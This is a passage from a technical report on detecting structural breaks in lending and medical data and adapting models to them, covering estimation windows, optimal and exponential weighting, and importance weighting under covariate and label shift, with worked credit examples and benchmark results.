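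*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that combines two approaches to monitoring medical data. One compares the distribution of the data between periods, mainly using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the change of mix in Example B, the distance is 0.27. The software can also plot each month as a point, with similar months close together, so that a user can tell an abrupt break from a seasonal pattern.

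The other approach is to train a model on each period and test it on the others, which shows directly whether old records still produce good predictions. Fernández-Narro and colleagues want to prevent "silent failures", in which a system keeps producing predictions without a warning although its assumptions no longer hold. Monitoring inputs cannot prevent all of these failures, and measuring performance requires outcomes.

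Their software can also compare the inputs separately for each outcome. In Example B, the self-employed make up 43% of defaulters before the rise in their default rate and 56% afterwards, so this comparison can reveal a concept shift that the ordinary index misses. But the PSI among defaulters is only 0.06, which still counts as stable under the customary thresholds. The lender would do better to compare each group's default rate with the model's estimate.

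### Outcomes that arrive late

A lender using a model that predicts default within 12 months has to wait a year for each loan's complete outcome. This delay can also make an abrupt break look gradual. Suppose a lender grants 100 loans a month to self-employed borrowers, and their defaults are spread evenly over the first year. A break then raises the yearly default rate from 6% to 10%, for existing loans as well as new ones.

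One month after the break, the lender completes its records on loans that spent 11 months in the old regime and one in the new. Their expected default rate is only 6.3%. The expected rate for newly completed loans rises a little every month and reaches 10% a year after the break. If the lender tests all loans completed since the break against the old rate of 6%, the expected z-value passes 1.645 after eight months.

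The lender can learn much sooner if it doesn't wait for complete outcomes. It has about 1,200 self-employed loans less than a year old, which used to produce about six defaults a month and now produce ten. The expected z-value for this count is 1.6 after one month and 2.3 after two. In reality defaults are not spread evenly over a loan's first year, so the lender has to compare loans of the same age. Many lenders also record a default only when a payment is 90 days overdue, which delays detection by about three months under either method.

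Early arrears, such as payments 30 days overdue, give a faster signal, but a break can also change how well they predict default. For example, if a new scheme lets borrowers postpone payments, arrears may fall while borrowers' finances get worse.

Six months after granting a set of loans, the lender knows which borrowers have defaulted, but not yet which will get through the first year without defaulting. If it calculates the default rate only from loans with a known outcome, the rate will be 100%. If it counts every other loan as good, the rate will be too low. Comparing the set with earlier loans at the same age avoids both errors.

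A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This matters most after an alarm. A lender that responds by rejecting all self-employed applicants will soon have no recent repayment records for them, so it won't be able to tell from its own data when their default rate has come down.

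## Deciding how much old data to keep

A lender that has found a break could discard all records from before it. The remaining records would all come from the current regime, but there might be too few for a reliable estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that forecasters can often reduce their errors by keeping some older records, even if they know exactly when the break happened.

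### When old records help

In Example A, the lender has 80 monthly loss rates from before a break and 20 from after it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The lender wants to estimate the current average loss rate. Including old months biases the estimate towards the old level but reduces its variance by averaging out more of the noise. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

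If the old months share a total weight of *W* and the new months share the rest, the mean squared error is

(*W* · λ)² + *W*² / *n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *W*)² / *n*<sub>2</sub>,

where λ is the break size and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of old and new months. The first term is the squared bias and the other two are the variance.

If the lender discards the old months, *W* is 0 and the error is 1/20 = 0.05. If it treats all 100 months alike, *W* is 0.8 and the error is 0.64λ² + 0.01. These are equal when λ is 0.25, which is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. That is no coincidence. For any numbers of old and new months, keeping everything beats discarding the old data exactly when

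λ < √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>),

and the right-hand side is that standard error.

A break at this limit has an expected z-value of 1, so a test has only a 17% chance of detecting it, as calculated earlier. Tests therefore rarely detect breaks small enough for a lender to ignore, but they also miss many larger ones. A test misses a break of size 0.5 about half the time, and keeping all the old months then raises the error from 0.05 to 0.17.

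The limit falls as new data arrive. With 80 old months, it is 0.46 after five new months, 0.25 after 20 and 0.16 after 80. The limit is higher when the new months are noisier. In Example A, if the standard deviation of the noise doubles at the break, keeping everything is better for breaks of up to 0.54 old standard deviations.

Pesaran and Timmermann reached the same conclusions for regressions with several inputs. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when there are few new records, and when the noise increased at the break. Their proofs assume that the inputs are independent of the noise in every period. A model that forecasts this month's loss rate from last month's violates that assumption, so they studied such models with simulations.

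### Windows and weights

The lender doesn't have to choose between all and nothing. It can extend the estimation window a little way past the break. With *k* old months in the window, the error is

(*k*λ / (*k* + 20))² + 1/(*k* + 20).

For a break of size 0.25, the best window contains 13 old months and has an error of 0.040.

It is better still to keep every old month but give it less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, proved that after a single break in the mean the best weights are the same for all months within a regime and change only at the break. The old months should share a total weight of

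*W* = (1/*n*<sub>2</sub>) / (λ² + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>).

| Break size | New months only | All months equally | Best window | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 (13 old months) | 0.030 (40% on old months) |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.048 (2 old months) | 0.042 (16% on old months) |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.650 | 0.050 (1 old month) | 0.048 (5% on old months) |

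The formula weights the old and new averages in inverse proportion to their mean squared errors as estimates of the new level. For the old average, that error is λ² + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>. The λ² term does not shrink as old months are added, so all the old months together never count for more than 1/λ² new ones. That limit is 16 new months for a break of size 0.25, four for 0.5 and one for 1. After a break of size 0.5, a second decade of old records adds almost nothing.

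These gains are in estimating the average level of losses. The error in forecasting a single month also includes that month's noise, which has a variance of 1. For a break of size 0.25, optimal weights therefore reduce the total forecast error only from 1.05 to 1.03.

Optimal weights also leave some bias in the estimate. In Example A the bias never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.02 percentage points if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But it is always towards the old regime, so after a rise in losses the estimate will tend to be too low. Bank supervisors worry mostly about underestimates, but the mean squared error gives them no more weight than overestimates of the same size.

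With several breaks, the best weights can be higher for the oldest data than for the newest. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations and breaks after the 30th and the 60th. The first regime's level is half a standard deviation below the current one, and the second regime's is one and a half above it. Each of the first 30 observations then gets about 20% more weight than each of the latest 40, because their downward bias offsets the upward bias from the middle regime. If the lender knows the break sizes exactly, this weighting more than halves the error compared with using only the latest 40. But a provider could hardly call the oldest records representative on the ground that their bias offsets another regime's.

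### Guessing the size of the break

The best weights depend on the size of the break, which the lender has to estimate from the same few months. Boot and Pick show that optimal weighting mixes the average of all months with the average of the new months in the proportion 1 to *z*², where *z* is the true break size divided by the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. The lender can only use the observed *z*, which varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.

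In Example A, this raises the error from 0.030 to 0.041 for a break of size 0.25, and from 0.042 to 0.057 for a break of size 0.5. So for the larger break, the lender would do better to discard the old months, even though it knows when the break happened.

Many lenders would instead test for a break, discard the old data if the test detects one, and otherwise keep everything. With a test at the 5% level, the error is 0.060, 0.107 and 0.058 for the three break sizes. Always discarding the old months would give a smaller error in all three cases. Testing first is better only if there is a good chance that little or nothing has changed, since its error without a break is 0.021.

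The 5% level is too strict for this purpose. If the lender discards the old months whenever the z-value is above 1 or below -1, the errors are 0.054, 0.060 and 0.050.

It can be safer to fix the weight in advance. Suppose the lender expects a break size of about 0.5, perhaps based on earlier breaks, and gives the old months a total weight of 16% whatever the new data look like. The error is then 0.037, 0.042 and 0.061. This is smaller than the error from discarding the old months for any break size up to 0.75, so the lender's guess only has to be roughly right.

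### Rules that do not need a date

Exponential weighting is the standard method for a lender that can't date the break. Each month counts γ times as much as the month after it, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a month loses half its weight in about 14 months, and the old months in Example A have 35% of the total weight, compared with 12% when γ = 0.90.

Pesaran and colleagues show that such weights are close to ideal when the level drifts a little every month. A γ of 0.95 suits a level whose random monthly changes have a standard deviation of about 5% of the noise's standard deviation. After a single break, these weights are a compromise, because they decline smoothly while the ideal weights change abruptly at the break.

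The lender can also average across windows. It estimates the loss rate from the last five months, the last six, and so on up to all 100, and takes the mean of the 96 results. Recent months count more because they appear in more of the windows. Pesaran and colleagues also propose "robust" weights, which average the optimal weights over all possible break dates. In a long history of *T* months, the weight of month *t* is roughly −ln(1 − *t*/*T*) / *T*. These weights don't depend on the break size either.

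| Error in Example A | Date needed? | No break | Break size 0.25 | Break size 0.5 | Break size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New months only | Yes | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Test at 5%, then all or new months | Yes | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Optimal weights, estimated size | Yes | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Fixed 16% on old months | Yes | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
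| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | No | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.90 | No | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Average across windows | No | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.270 |
| Robust weights | No | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.249 |

No rule is best in every case. Robust weights and averaging across windows work well for small breaks and badly for large ones. Exponential weights with γ = 0.90 are never much worse than using only the new months, so they are a sensible default for a lender that suspects a large recent break but can't date it. If nothing has changed, though, their error is about five times the 0.010 that the lender would get from weighting all 100 months equally.

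### Evidence from simulations and GDP forecasts

Discarding old data is riskier when the break date is unknown, because a wrong estimate makes the window too short or lets pre-break records in. Boot and Pick calculated how large a break must be before a forecast from the post-break data alone beats one from all the data. If the lender knows the date, the break must exceed one standard error, as derived above. If the lender has to estimate the date, the threshold ranges from about three standard errors for a break early in the history to 1.2 for a late one. In Example A, the limit rises from 0.25 to about 0.33.

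Boot and Pick built a test that detects a break only if it is significantly larger than this limit. When the break date is known, the critical value at the 5% level rises from 3.84 to 7.00. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to discard old data. That may suit a forecaster, but someone with a legal duty to use representative data should arguably have to justify keeping records from before a suspected break.

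Pesaran and colleagues compared the methods in 10,000 simulated histories, each with 100 observations and a break after the 90th. The table shows each method's forecast error divided by the error from weighting all observations equally, so a figure above 1 means the method made forecasts worse.

| Method | Break size 0.5 | Break size 1 | Break size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, break known | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
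| Optimal weights, date and size estimated | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Post-break data only, date estimated | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Exponential weights, γ estimated | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.337 |
| Average across windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |
| Robust weights, any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust weights, break in last quarter | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |

For a break of size 0.5, estimating the date and size turned a gain of 12.5% into a small loss. For a break of size 2, estimation barely reduced the gain because such a break is easy to find. The last row shows that a forecaster who knew only that the break was somewhere in the last quarter of the history got most of the benefit of knowing its exact date and size, at least for the two smaller sizes. This result matters most in practice because a lender often knows roughly when a break happened, such as when a new law or a lockdown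 began.

Pesaran and Timmermann had found a similar pattern in models that forecast from past values and one other input. They compared five approaches:

- using only data from after the estimated break;
- calculating the best window from the estimated date and size;
- cross-validation, which picks the window that would have forecast the most recent observations best;
- averaging forecasts across windows, with more weight on windows that forecast well;
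- averaging them equally.

In one experiment, the effect of the other input rose by half after 75 of 100 observations. The equal average, which needed no break date, reduced the error by 21% compared with using all the data, while using only data from after the estimated break reduced it by 14%. When the effect doubled instead, using only the later data reduced the error by 60% and the equal average reduced it by 44%. When only the noise changed, quadrupling, discarding the data before the estimated break *increased* the error by 21%.

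Cross-validation did poorly after late breaks, partly because it sets aside the most recent observations for comparing windows. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last 25 and required at least ten more for fitting, so the window had to start by the 65th observation. After a break at the 75th, it therefore always contained old data. A lender with 20 months of new data would have the same problem.

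Results on real data were less clear. Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For forecasts one quarter ahead, using only data from after the estimated breaks increased the average error by 19% compared with weighting all the data equally, while robust weights reduced it by about 8%. For forecasts a year ahead, robust weights reduced the error by less than 1% on average, and between 2001 and 2006 they did 10% worse than equal weights.

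### An adaptive window

A lender can also let the window change as data arrive. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, present a method that looks for the longest window with no sign of a break. To decide whether it can use the last 500 days, for example, it compares them with every shorter window on its list. The comparison with the last 100 days works as follows:

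1. Fit the model to the last 500 days and, separately, to the last 100.
2. Measure how much worse the 500-day version does on the last 100 days.
3. Draw 100 days at random, with replacement, from the last 100. Refit the model to them and measure how much worse this version does on the actual 100 days. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Reject the 500-day window if its shortfall in step 2 is larger than 90% of those in step 3.

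Step 3 shows how much worse a model would perform by chance alone. If the days are correlated, the method draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single ones. In large samples, each comparison wrongly rejects a good window about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues have no such figure for the whole procedure, which makes many overlapping comparisons.

In tests on simulated series of 2,000 observations, the method forecast the level that losses exceed only 5% of the time. In three settings with abrupt breaks, its mean squared errors were 0.019, 0.059 and 0.043, compared with 0.028, 0.156 and 0.059 for the best fixed window, of 250 observations. When the mean drifted randomly, the fixed window did equally well in one setting and slightly better in another.

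Li and colleagues also forecast large daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, from the end of 2006 to October 2025. The adaptive window had an average score of 2.26% (lower is better), against 2.36% for a 250-day window and 2.44% for the full history. They also examined three crises separately. An older adaptive method did better than the adaptive window in the financial crisis and the pandemic, and a fixed 750-day window did better during the tariff turmoil of 2025.

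These results may not carry over to a lender with monthly data. In the simulations where only the mean changed, it jumped by two or four standard deviations, and hundreds of new observations soon followed. In Example A, comparing all 100 months with the last 20 would reject the full history about 20%, 56% and 98% of the time for the three break sizes, hardly more often than an ordinary test at a known date. With the adaptive method, the lender doesn't have to name a date, but small breaks are almost as hard to detect as with the ordinary test.

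### Recent data and small groups

A short window can leave out conditions that will matter later. In *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, Pesaran and Smith (2024) recount how the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England's chief economist in 2023 why the Bank looked at only 30 years of inflation when it had existed for over 300. He replied that the policy regime had been different in the past 30 years, when the Bank had an inflation target. That is a good reason for a short window, but the 30 years up to 2019 contained no shock as large as the pandemic or the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for early 2023, but it turned out to be 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, so the choice of window was probably not the main cause.

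Short windows also leave few records of small groups. Suppose a lender receives 4,000 applications a month and, for simplicity, accepts them all. One group makes up 2% of applicants and has a default rate of 5%. The relative standard error of an estimated default rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of defaults.

| Window | Loans to the group | Expected defaults | Relative error | Approximate 95% range for the default rate |
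|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 960 | 48 | 14% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 3 months | 240 | 12 | 29% | 2.2% to 7.8% |

If the other borrowers also default at 5%, three months of loans to all borrowers produce 600 defaults, and the estimated overall default rate has a relative error of only 4%. A lender that checks only this overall error could therefore shorten the window without noticing how unreliable its estimate for the small group has become.

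The rule for ignoring breaks gives different answers for the group and for the whole book. Suppose a break happened three months ago and the lender has nine months of older loans with complete outcomes. (It would have to wait for the new loans' outcomes, but that doesn't affect the comparison.) The standard error of the difference between the old and new default rates is about 0.23 percentage points for the whole book and about 1.6 points for the group. If every borrower's default rate rose by one point, the lender should discard the old loans when it estimates the overall rate but keep them when it estimates the group's.

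Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups a system will assess. Discarding the old loans makes the data more like current applicants as a whole but leaves fewer examples from small groups. The provider can use older data for small groups than for large ones, as long as it documents the reason and checks that the break did not affect the small groups especially strongly.

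The lender can also combine the two windows. It uses all 12 months to estimate the ratio of the group's default rate to everyone else's, and the last three months to estimate the current overall default rate. If the break changed all default rates in the same proportion, the relative error for the group is then about 15%, compared with 29% from the recent loans alone.

But a break can also change how risky some borrowers are relative to others. In Example B, the default rate of the self-employed rises to 10%, while that of employees stays at 2%. A lender that assumed the self-employed were still three times as likely to default as employees would match the new overall rate with estimates of 2.6% for employees and 7.7% for the self-employed. It would then overestimate the risk of every employee and still underestimate that of every self-employed borrower.

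## Reweighting old data to match a new population

A lender can weight old records by the type of borrower as well as by age, as in the previous section. If the self-employed are more common among new applicants than among past borrowers, each old loan to a self-employed borrower counts for more. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows how to fit a model with such weights. The method is meant for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes.

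### From an old average to a new one

Suppose a lender wants the average of some quantity *L* over the new population, such as the default rate or a model's error, but has outcomes only for old loans. Under covariate shift,

average of *L* over the new population = average of *w*(*x*) · *L* over the old population,

where *w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*). This ratio is the importance weight: how common a kind of case is in the target population divided by how common it is in the training data.

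To prove this, let *m*(*x*) be the average of *L* among cases with inputs *x*. The new average is the sum of *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) · *m*(*x*) over all values of *x*. Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) gives the sum of *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) · *w*(*x*) · *m*(*x*), which is the weighted average over the old population.

Reweighting works under two conditions. First, *m*(*x*) must be the same in both populations, so borrowers with the same file must default as often as before. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in their demographics, while the same symptoms still indicate the same disease. Second, the old data must cover every kind of new case, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. For example, a bank that has never lent to delivery riders has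 no records of them to reweight.

In Example B, the self-employed share of loans rises from 20% to 50%. Employees get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the self-employed a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted default rate is

0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 6% = 4.0%,

which is correct, while the unweighted old loans give 2.8%.

The price is a noisier estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². For 1,000 old loans it is

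1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640,

so the weighted loans carry about as much information as 640 loans from the new population. If only 1% of the old loans had gone to the self-employed, the figure would be 40.

Even an effective sample size of 640 is too high for the default rate, because the formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups. Here the self-employed have both the larger weight and the more variable outcomes, so the 1,000 old loans give an estimate only about as precise as 500 new ones would. The self-employed account for three of the four percentage points in that estimate, and only about 12 of them defaulted.

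Shimodaira also proposed a compromise, described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), of raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In Example B, a power of 0.5 gives an estimate of 3.3% and an effective sample size of 900. The estimate is too low on average but varies less than with full weights. With 1,000 old loans, its typical error (root mean squared error) is 0.93 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.88 from full weights. With 500 loans it is better, at 1.14 against 1.24. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best.

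### Estimating the weights

With one input, a lender can simply count. With 30 inputs, most combinations occur once or never, so it needs another way to estimate the ratio. The standard solution is to train a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. *JAWS* (2022) does this with logistic regression and with random forests. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pool the old loans and the new applications, and mark each as old or new.
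2. Train a classifier on the inputs to estimate *q*(*x*), the probability that a case with inputs *x* is new.
3. Give each old loan the weight *q*(*x*) / (1 − *q*(*x*)), multiplied by the number of old cases and divided by the number of new ones.

With 1,000 old loans and 1,000 new applications, the pool in Example B contains 700 self-employed people, 500 of them new. The odds that a self-employed person is new are therefore 500 to 200, or 2.5, which is the weight calculated above.

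None of these steps uses the outcomes of new loans, so a lender can calculate weights within weeks of a break.

The classifier can also separate old cases from new ones too well. This can happen if the data include the application date, or a question that the lender added to its form last year. The classifier then rates hardly any old loans as likely to be new, and those few get nearly all the weight. The lender should leave out fields that only show when a record was made, and check the effective sample size. But leaving out an input that affects repayment may violate the first condition.

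*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, EPA, that avoids estimating the ratio. EPA sorts every input and the model's predictions into ten bands, then looks for the most equal weights that give the old data the same share in each band as the new data. Keeping the weights close to equal prevents a few records from dominating.

### When the frequency of outcomes changes

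Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the inputs: *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*). Nobody knows the new frequency of outcomes yet, but an existing model's predictions can reveal it. Suppose a test flags 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't, and in January it flags 31% of all patients. If *f* is the share with flu, then

0.8 · *f* + 0.1 · (1 − *f*) = 0.31,

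so *f* is 30%. If only 10% of the patients in the old records had flu, their records get a weight of 3 and all others a weight of about 0.78.

The same equation misleads when its assumption is wrong. If a lender applies it to the new mix in Example B, with self-employment in place of the flag, it gets a default rate of 130%, which is obviously impossible. The error is harder to notice in the earlier case, where the self-employed share rose only to 25%. There the same reasoning gave a default rate of 24%, which software would report without a warning.

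### Matched on every input and still wrong

Suppose both changes happen at once in Example B. Half of the new borrowers are self-employed, and their default rate has risen to 10%.

| Default rate | Old loans, unweighted | Old loans, weighted | New population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changes | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| The mix changes and the self-employed default more | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

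The weights are the same in both rows because they depend only on the inputs. After weighting, the population stability index is exactly 0. The old data match the new population on every input the lender records, but the estimate is still two percentage points too low. With 1,000 old loans, its 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%, which excludes the true rate. More old loans would narrow the interval around 4.0%, so the lender would become more confident in the wrong figure.

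A provider could therefore produce a table showing that its weighted data perfectly match its current applicants, and an auditor who looked only at inputs would find nothing wrong.

Weighting can also fail when only the mix has changed. If nothing in the file indicates who is self-employed, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 2.8%.

### When weights improve a model

Reweighting can correct an average without improving a model's predictions for individual borrowers. A model that fits a separate default rate for each group in Example B estimates 2% and 6% with or without weights, because the weights change how much each group counts but not the default rate within it. A cruder model that gives everyone the same default rate estimates 2.8% without weights and 4.0% with them.

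Shimodaira showed more generally that weighting helps when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The line can't fit the curve everywhere, and the weights make it fit best where the new cases are. If the model can express the true relation, weighting mainly adds noise.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) argue in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that flexible models can be misspecified too, so they may still need weights. Some researchers doubt that modern models need them, because these models are far more flexible than a straight line.

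Under label shift, weights matter even for a model that was perfect on the old data. A cough is a stronger sign of flu in January than in June, so the correct prediction for the same patient changes. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) compared label shift with covariate shift in 200 simulated runs, using one model that could express the true curve and one that could not. Under covariate shift, the first model did as well without weights as with them, but under label shift both models had clearly larger errors without weights.

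### What happens in real data

In theory, the value of reweighting depends on what changes and on how simple the model is. The first large benchmarks of real shifts give only indirect evidence, because none tested weights designed to match a known new population.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained models on older records and tested them on later ones. Their six tasks included predicting deaths in hospital and sorting news headlines. With ordinary training, performance fell by 4 to 18 points on all six tasks. None of the 12 other methods was consistently better than ordinary training. The method closest to reweighting, which gives more weight to the periods on which the model does worst, improved the prediction of hospital deaths from 72.9 to 76.9 points but did worse than ordinary training on the other five tasks. Yao and colleagues chose gradual changes, so their results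 may not apply to abrupt breaks.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks using data in tables, the usual format for loan records. In a task predicting whether borrowers would repay home equity credit lines, a well-tuned model's accuracy fell by 22.6 points when it was applied to borrowers with a different level of risk. No method consistently beat boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Methods designed to withstand label shift often reduced accuracy. But Gardner and colleagues assumed that the modeller knows nothing about the new population, whereas a lender can see its new applications.

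In a 2023 conference paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues asked which kind of shift makes models perform worse. They used US census records and traffic data, mostly training a model in one place and testing it in another. To separate the causes, they reweighted the data from the training and test settings to a shared population of the kinds of cases common in both. If a model does worse on that population with outcomes from the test setting than with outcomes from the training setting, a different mix of cases can't be the reason.

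In 87% of the 169 pairs examined in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80% rather than 87%). Methods that reweight groups or outcome classes did no better than the boosted trees they were built on.

This counts against reweighting, though the selection of cases exaggerates the problem somewhat. Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large falls in accuracy, so their figure doesn't show how often the mix changes while the relation stays the same. Nearly all of their comparisons were between places. The one natural case where the changed mix caused most of the fall was a comparison between years, with a model predicting public health insurance coverage in New York in 2010 and then in 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the changed relation caused only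 13% of that. One case is too few to conclude that changes over time are usually milder.

Some changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes came from a missing input. A model trained to predict incomes in California lost about ten percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added people's proficiency in English as an input, the loss shrank to about two points. Adding it made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota.

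*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study last revised in August 2025, later confirmed the main finding on more data, with 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation were again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model and its settings mattered more.

Newer models also do worse after a shift. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift data sets, and all nine did worse after the shift, by 0.003 to 0.060. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 data sets but did not test reweighting. It found that the foundation models were competitive on data sets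 of up to 100,000 rows that were split by time.

### A direct test

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested reweighting. They created 292 artificial shifts by splitting income, loan and health data by one input at a time, so that mainly the mix changed. They also used US census records from different states and years, where anything could change. In each case they continued training an existing model on more old records, with or without weights, and for comparison on records from the new population with known outcomes.

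The table shows by what percentage this improved the model's performance on the new population. Each row covers shifts that had increased the original model's error by the amount in brackets.

| Model and shift | Old data, unweighted | Old data, classifier weights | Old data, EPA weights | New data with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, artificial (up to 0.11) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
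| Boosted trees, census (0.14 to 0.24) | 12.9 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| Linear model, artificial (up to 0.15) | 2.2 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 6.1 |
| Linear model, census (0.16 to 0.32) | −4.1 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 52.1 |

For boosted trees, weighting added almost nothing to ordinary training. Amoukou and colleagues report no error bars, so a difference of 0.2 points means little. On the census data, new outcomes more than doubled the improvement, as one would expect if the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed as well as the population mix.

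Weighting made a large difference for the linear model, as Shimodaira's theory predicts. But the gain is suspiciously large, because weighted old data are a substitute for new data and yet did better than new data in seven of the eight linear comparisons on artificial and census shifts. Part of the gain may therefore come from how the models were set up.

Weighting could also do harm. When Amoukou and colleagues trained new boosted trees from scratch on the weighted data from the artificial shifts, the new trees performed 51% to 82% worse than the original model with either kind of weights. Trees trained on the unweighted data performed within 2% of the original model.

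They also used the weights to estimate a model's error on the new population. For the artificial shifts that increased the error, estimates from classifier weights were off by less than 0.03 on average. For census shifts that raised the error by 0.24 to 0.34, they were off by 0.17, at least half of the increase. EPA reduced this gap to about 0.06. So weights that give good estimates when only the mix changes can give estimates that are far off when the relation changes too.

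Reweighting also helped weak neural networks more often than strong ones. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates weights for training examples from features the network has learned rather than from the raw inputs. This method beat ordinary training in all ten comparisons when the networks started from random values, but in only two of ten when they started from pretrained values.

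### The case for reweighting

These results give little support for reweighting as a general cure, but they don't rule it out where the shift is mainly in the mix of cases. Such shifts can seriously reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues created one from Californian census records by training mostly on one age group and testing mostly on the other. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, although the relation between inputs and income had not changed.

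Reweighting is most useful for estimating overall figures, such as the average default rate or a model's average error on old test data. It also suits simple scorecards, which many lenders prefer because they are easy to explain. A lender that uses flexible boosted trees has less to gain from reweighting and should compare the weighted model with an unweighted one before using it.

The lender still has to check that the relation holds, which it cannot do from old outcomes and new applications alone. A modest number of new outcomes can help. In Example B, the weighted old data imply that 12 of 200 new self-employed borrowers will default. If their default rate has risen to 10%, the lender should expect 20 defaults, which gives a z-value of about 2.4.

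Collecting outcomes where the relation is most likely to have changed also helps. When Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican records to the Californian data, accuracy improved more if the records came from the group with the largest change than if they came from the whole population. The lender in Example B could concentrate on the self-employed. If it finds that 10% of them now default, it can keep the weights for the mix and replace only their old default rate of 6%, which gives the correct overall rate of 6.0%.

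## Predicting when the new regime has supplied little or no data

In the first weeks after a break, a lender has new applications but no new outcomes, so it can't check the assumption behind reweighting. A short proof shows that no other method avoids this problem.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that after a break the self-employed applicants either all repay or all default. The old loans and the new applications are the same in both cases.

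1. Any procedure, however sophisticated, turns these data into a prediction for each applicant.
2. The data are the same in both worlds, so the predictions are too.
3. Each prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. If the procedure is wrong about 30% of applicants in the first world, it is wrong about 70% in the second.
4. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

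Adding more old loans would not help, and neither would guessing at random. The argument also applies to less extreme cases. If the default rate of the self-employed could be either 6% or 10%, any single estimate is off by at least two percentage points for one of the two rates.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved something stronger. They looked at three assumptions that researchers often make:

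- the old and new cases have similar inputs;
- a single model of the kind in use would have a low error on both;
- the same inputs lead to the same outcomes as before (covariate shift).

The first two together are enough to learn from old outcomes. Covariate shift plus either one of the others is not.

In a lending version of their construction, every earlier borrower has an income of an odd number of euros and every new applicant has an even one. The two income distributions are practically identical. Covariate shift also holds, because no income occurs in both groups and so no income can carry a different risk in each. Yet all the old borrowers may have repaid while all the new ones will default. The only reason nobody expects this is that people believe similar incomes mean similar risks, which is a further assumption.

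The positive result has a simple form, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, writes as

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + *A* + *L*.

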